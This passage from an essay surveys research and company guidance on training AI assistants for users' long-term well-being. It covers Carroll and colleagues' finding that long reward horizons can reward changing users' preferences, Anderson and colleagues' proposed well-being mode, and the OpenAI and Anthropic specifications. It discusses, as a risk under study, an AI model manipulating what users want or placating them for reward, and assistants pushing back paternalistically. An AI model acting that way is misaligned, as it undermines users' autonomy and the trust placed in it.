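A longer reward horizon can remove some bad incentives and create others. It discourages clickbait, which gets a click today but erodes trust later. Changing what a person wants, however, often lowers their satisfaction at first and raises it slowly afterward. If the change lowers satisfaction by 20 points once and then raises it by 2 points a week, the total is a loss of 4 points over eight weeks but a gain of 84 over a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible states of mind. If the new state yields enough extra reward on average, bringing it about is always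 worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Replacing an end-of-dialogue reward with later satisfaction could therefore strengthen the incentive to manipulate.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious, which they call ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing:

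EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The AI then picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy improves on for one θ without doing worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

A developer could try a weaker version that rewards the chatbot only if the user consents to being challenged before the chat and approves of the result later. For example, Ben says beforehand that he wants to quit and is happy for the chatbot to challge him, and three months later he says he is glad it did. This would rule out rewards for converting Bob or soothing Alice. It wouldn't protect Derek's future self until the damage was done, and it would give no reward for helping people reach a good decision they had never considered. Still, requiring consent beforehand would make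 it harder to manufacture approval afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues rely on invented examples and assume that the AI knows exactly how a person would judge its actions in each state of mind. They don't show how often real systems change people in these ways. They have some hope that an AI could acceptably help people whose preferences change, because people already do this for their friends without a theory of how to do it.

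### A mode trained for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a mode with a longer-term goal. Users would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Whenever the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, based on the evidence or the user's own goals.

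Their main example is someone who keeps asking whether a person they are dating has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer the first time. After several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a rating of any single reply would never penalise it. They suggest three kinds of training signal that might, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
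- Train a model to predict how things will turn out from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Collect real outcomes and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Reward shaping can help with the second of these, but Anderson and colleagues note that it only spreads an existing goal over the conversation. They would also train for truthfulness and the user's control over the decision as separate goals, and set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

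Some critics would rather keep the ordinary model and change the product around it, for instance by adding reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features would have to work against a model still trained to please.

The more serious objection is paternalism. People disagree about what a good life is, and a company that trains an assistant for "well-being" has to choose some version of it. An assistant that pushes back on users' choices could end up nagging or bullying them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement, and be free to overrule the assistant or switch modes. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because the default settings and the names of the modes also steer people, and they want outsiders to audit both.

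Letting users choose the mode answers the complaint that the assistant would impose itself on people who never asked for it. It is less convincing on what the assistant should aim for, since a user who selects "coach" hasn't agreed to any particular idea of well-being. The right to switch modes also means that Alice can turn off the coach and order fast food even though she had asked the assistant to refuse. Many people would accept letting her later wish override her earlier one, but that is a choice about whose judgement counts. Anderson and colleagues haven't yet trained such a mode.

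### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The companies that make the most widely used assistants publish documents describing how the assistants should behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts most weight on the user's freedom. It describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, while also minimising harm. OpenAI said when introducing the February version that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. That version also told the assistant not to agree to everything and allowed it to push back politely against requests that go against the user's best interests.

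In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic addresses long-term interests more directly. Helpfulness there means more than following instructions or pleasing the user. Claude should consider how users' lives will go in the long run as well as what they want now, without being paternalistic or dishonest, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants code fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. By the same reasoning, it might remind Alice of what she had asked for and then help her order the burger.

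Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match it. How much the long run should count is also a matter of judgement. A model or human rater can judge whether a reply seems to show concern for someone's future, but that judgement also comes at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows the outcome.
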